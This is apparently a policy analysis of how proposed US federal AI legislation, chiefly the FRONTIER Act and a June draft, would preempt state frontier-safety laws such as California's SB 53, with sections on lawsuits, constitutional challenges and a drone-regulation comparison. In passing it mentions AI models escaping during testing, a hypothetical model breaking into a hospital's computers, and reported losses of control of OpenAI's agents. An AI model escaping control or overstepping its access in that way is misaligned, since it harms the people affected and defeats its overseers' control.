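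Readers of the draft disagreed about which state laws it would preempt. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office also expected it to displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on identifying AI-generated content.

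Bullock thought courts would go much further and consider what a law does in practice. The Supreme Court did that in 2012, when it struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the sales ban in effect regulated them. A state law on how chatbots talk to children could be struck down for the same reason if a company can comply only by retraining its model. Bullock included a Texas ban on developing AI to make child sexual abuse material among the laws that would almost certainly be struck down.

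Federal law might displace only part of SB 53. The duty to report a model's escape during testing concerns development, but if a model already on sale breaks into a hospital's computers, California could argue that its reporting rule applies after deployment and so survives.

The draft's federal duties closely follow California's, with the same revenue threshold and reporting deadlines, but incident reports would go to a federal center. The draft also adds audits, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office outlines. Federally licensed private organizations would judge whether a company's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. State attorneys general could receive the audit reports and sue for penalties, but a federal suit over the same violation would pause the state's suit.

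The audit requirement and the preemption would both expire after three years, and states could not enforce their own laws until then. If Congress enacted the draft in March 2027, for example, Illinois could not require its first two annual audits, in 2028 and 2029.

### The narrower FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a more limited bill in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports. This preemption has no expiry date. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets. The bill would not preempt general laws, laws that protect minors, or most rules for the people and businesses that use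 AI.

In several ways the federal duties would be stricter than California's:

| | California, SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Minimum content of a framework | Ten subjects, with no standard for each | Nine subjects, with minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department |
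| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if someone is hurt or killed | Reportable in every case |
| Outside checks | None required | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Commerce Secretary can suspend it for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days |

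The federal definition of an incident would almost certainly have required OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 leaves open how much a developer would owe for publishing its framework 100 days late, but under the federal daily penalty it could owe up to $100 million. The spending test would cover a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells very little.

The bill would make an emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would replace improvised measures like the one on June 12, when the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. In practice, that forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

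The wording of the preemption clause could create a gap in enforcement and a dispute over which state duties it covers. Developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their first federal frameworks, but the ban on state enforcement has no such delay. Unless Congress fixes this, developers might have no enforceable framework for months. The clause's use of "new" is also ambiguous. It could refer to duties that states add after the bill becomes law, which would leave SB 53 in force, or to any duty that goes beyond the federal ones. The sponsors' summary supports the second reading, but a court would start from the text.

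The three areas do not include a ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York removed from the RAISE Act. A state that lost its disclosure law might therefore replace it with such a ban, which would be much stricter. Developers would argue that the ban conflicts with the Commerce Secretary's power to decide when a model is too dangerous, and they might well win.

### What the midterms changed

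If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both houses. On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely but notes that it would still need Trump's signature. If he vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

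A moratorium with nothing in exchange now looks very unlikely. A bill that replaces state rules with federal ones has a better chance, but Democrats have less reason to accept a ceiling than Trahan had in June. Congress may also pass nothing, as it did on human cloning, and the courts would then decide whether the state laws stand.

### Lawsuits against other AI laws

The known suits concern laws on discrimination, fake images and training data. Elon Musk's company xAI is a plaintiff in all of them.

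Colorado's 2024 AI Act was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about people. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The suits probably added pressure, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law and were looking for ways to soften it.

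xAI is challenging Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude pictures of people. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company in August, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). No ruling in that case has come to light. xAI also sued California over its law requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block that law while the case continued.

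Frontier-safety laws have probably escaped legal challenge so far because they cost developers little. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Even xAI publishes a framework under SB 53, although Bullock calls it "barebones". A developer facing an actual penalty from California would have more reason to sue.

### Could a court strike down a framework requirement?

#### Conflict with federal law

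A challenger would have to show that a developer cannot obey both state and federal law, or that the state law obstructs a purpose that Congress adopted. Under a mid-2026 executive order, the National Security Agency leads a voluntary program that tests the hacking abilities of frontier models. The best argument is that a state that made companies publish how they test for the same abilities could reveal things the agency wants to keep secret. In 2000, the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law on companies that did business with Burma because Congress had given the president control of sanctions.

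Without a federal statute on frontier safety, this challenge to California's law is weak. A voluntary program imposes no duty that SB 53 could contradict, and SB 53 lets companies redact material to protect national security. The Supreme Court also held in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) that federal officials' enforcement priorities do not preempt state law, because only federal law can.

#### The dormant Commerce Clause

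The dormant Commerce Clause doctrine limits state laws that burden interstate trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Large effects in other states are therefore not enough to invalidate a law.

After *Ross*, a challenger can still win by showing either that a state favors its own businesses or that the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds the local benefits. The justices disagreed about how to apply the second test, but six of the nine kept it in some form.

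A developer could argue that its position is worse than a pork producer's. A farmer can set aside some pigs for California, but nobody trains a separate frontier model for each state. California's rules therefore affect how a company in Texas builds a product for the whole country, and each additional state law adds deadlines and perhaps auditors.

The state would reply that SB 53 treats all developers alike, and that two of the main companies it regulates are in San Francisco. The burden can't be very heavy, because leading developers published similar documents before they had to, and the benefit is protection from a catastrophe. A framework requirement would probably survive on those facts. The challenge would be much stronger if one state required developers to publish something that another required them to keep secret.

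#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fees if you lose" to disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs. A state can usually require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. If the state makes a company give opinions on a disputed subject, judges may require a very strong reason and a narrowly drawn law, a test that few laws pass.

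Developers could rely on two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about a rule requiring online businesses to assess how their products might harm children and plan how to reduce that harm. Frontier developers likewise have to describe a danger that experts dispute and explain how they will address it.

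California could answer that the judges in those cases were worried about pressure on companies to suppress lawful speech. A framework instead covers matters such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon and how the company protects the model from theft. The company describes its own product and practices, and the state does not dictate its conclusions.

SB 53 lets companies choose their own thresholds, which also helps the challenger, because a company that chooses a threshold is giving an opinion. A law that required test results in a fixed format might be easier to defend. Incident reporting requirements are also safer from challenge, because the reports state what happened and go to the government in confidence.

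Compelled speech is the most serious of the three challenges, and Congress could not remove it by passing a law. Congress could authorize the states to burden interstate trade or declare that it does not want to preempt them. But the First Amendment also applies to Congress, so a ruling against SB 53's framework requirement would also threaten the one in the FRONTIER Act.

### How far the drone comparison goes

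Newton's drone ordinance failed in *Singer* mainly because the FAA already had rules on registration, altitude and line of sight. Almost no federal rules conflict with SB 53, so the early drone cases are a poor guide to how courts would treat frontier-AI laws today.

They would become a better guide if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would then set minimum standards and could suspend dangerous models, much as the FAA sets rules for aircraft and can ground them. It would also license organizations to assess the largest developers. States would have more trouble defending their own safety rules, even those the preemption clause did not cover.

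The distinction between how a drone is operated and what it is used for also applies to some AI laws. SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down resembled a rule on how to fly a drone safely, and New York's registration duty resembles Newton's drone registry. A ban on fake nude images concerns use, as does a ban on spying by drone.

Requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports are harder to classify as state or federal matters. They deal entirely with safety, which the FAA treats as its own responsibility in aviation, but they don't tell a developer how to train a model. The FRONTIER Act would make them a federal matter.

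The line between regulating use and regulating development is less clear for AI than for drones. A pilot can stop spying on a neighbor without changing the drone, but a developer may be able to stop a chatbot from harming children only by changing how it trains the model. A rule on use can therefore become a rule on development.

A federal floor would let states go beyond the federal rules, while a ceiling would not. The June draft proposed a ceiling that would last three years. The table shows what would probably happen to different kinds of state law:

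| State law | Three-year ceiling (June draft) | Ceiling in three areas (July bill) | Floor (Trahan's November proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks in all three states | Suspended | Displaced | Survive only where stricter |
| Annual audits in Illinois | Suspended | Displaced | Survive only if stricter |
| 72-hour incident reports in New York and Illinois | Suspended for incidents before release, unclear for later ones | Displaced | Survive if the federal rule is weaker |
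| Protection for whistleblowers in California and Illinois | Unclear | Probably survives | Survives where stronger |
| A ban on releasing dangerous models | Unclear, because the draft lets states regulate release but not the decision to release | Survives unless a court finds a conflict | Survives |
| Rules on chatbots for children | Unclear | Survive | Survive |
| Consumer protection and injury law | Survives | Survives | Survives |

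General consumer law matters more than its place in the table suggests. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that eight states sued OpenAI on October 14 for allegedly marketing ChatGPT as safe when it was not. California's November suit over the loss of control of OpenAI's agents also relies on general statutes. Either version of the bill would probably still allow both kinds of suit.

A federal floor would let states keep more protective laws, but somebody would have to decide which laws qualify. Suppose federal law gives a developer 15 days to report every loss of control, while New York gives it 72 hours but requires a report only if someone is hurt. New York's deadline is shorter, but its law covers fewer incidents. Congress could avoid that dispute by letting states enforce any duty that a company can meet while also obeying federal law.

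### One national standard or many state laws?

Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks do not stop at state lines and that bipartisan policy is more likely to last. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the FRONTIER Act, prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that supporters also think consistent rules would be better for innovation.

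The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is fair for AI laws in general but much weaker for frontier safety, where only three states have laws and two of them copied most of their definitions from the first.

A better argument for federal rules, which Bullock makes, is that states lack the staff and legal powers to regulate frontier AI well. Under the Illinois act, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete to be undemanding, and the act gives no agency express power to write rules that would prevent this. The Commerce Department could license auditors and revoke the licenses of lenient ones. It could also require xAI to publish a more informative framework. But the department's leaders would have to want to do these things, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

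In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), state lawmakers said they feared losing the power to protect people from AI's worst effects. Three states enacted frontier laws in a little over nine months, while Congress enacted none. Bullock wants a federal system but concluded that the June draft would do more harm than good, because it would also block stronger laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029. If Congress then failed to update its own rules, the country could be stuck with a framework designed for the models of 2026.

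Many state officials want federal AI regulation and also want to keep their own laws. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). Minimum federal standards that state attorneys general could enforce would meet that request without displacing state laws.

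State experiments have already helped Congress, since the June draft took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53. But the three state laws are nearly identical, so they test few ideas. The Illinois audits are the main exception, and a federal ceiling enacted in 2027 would end that experiment before the first audit.
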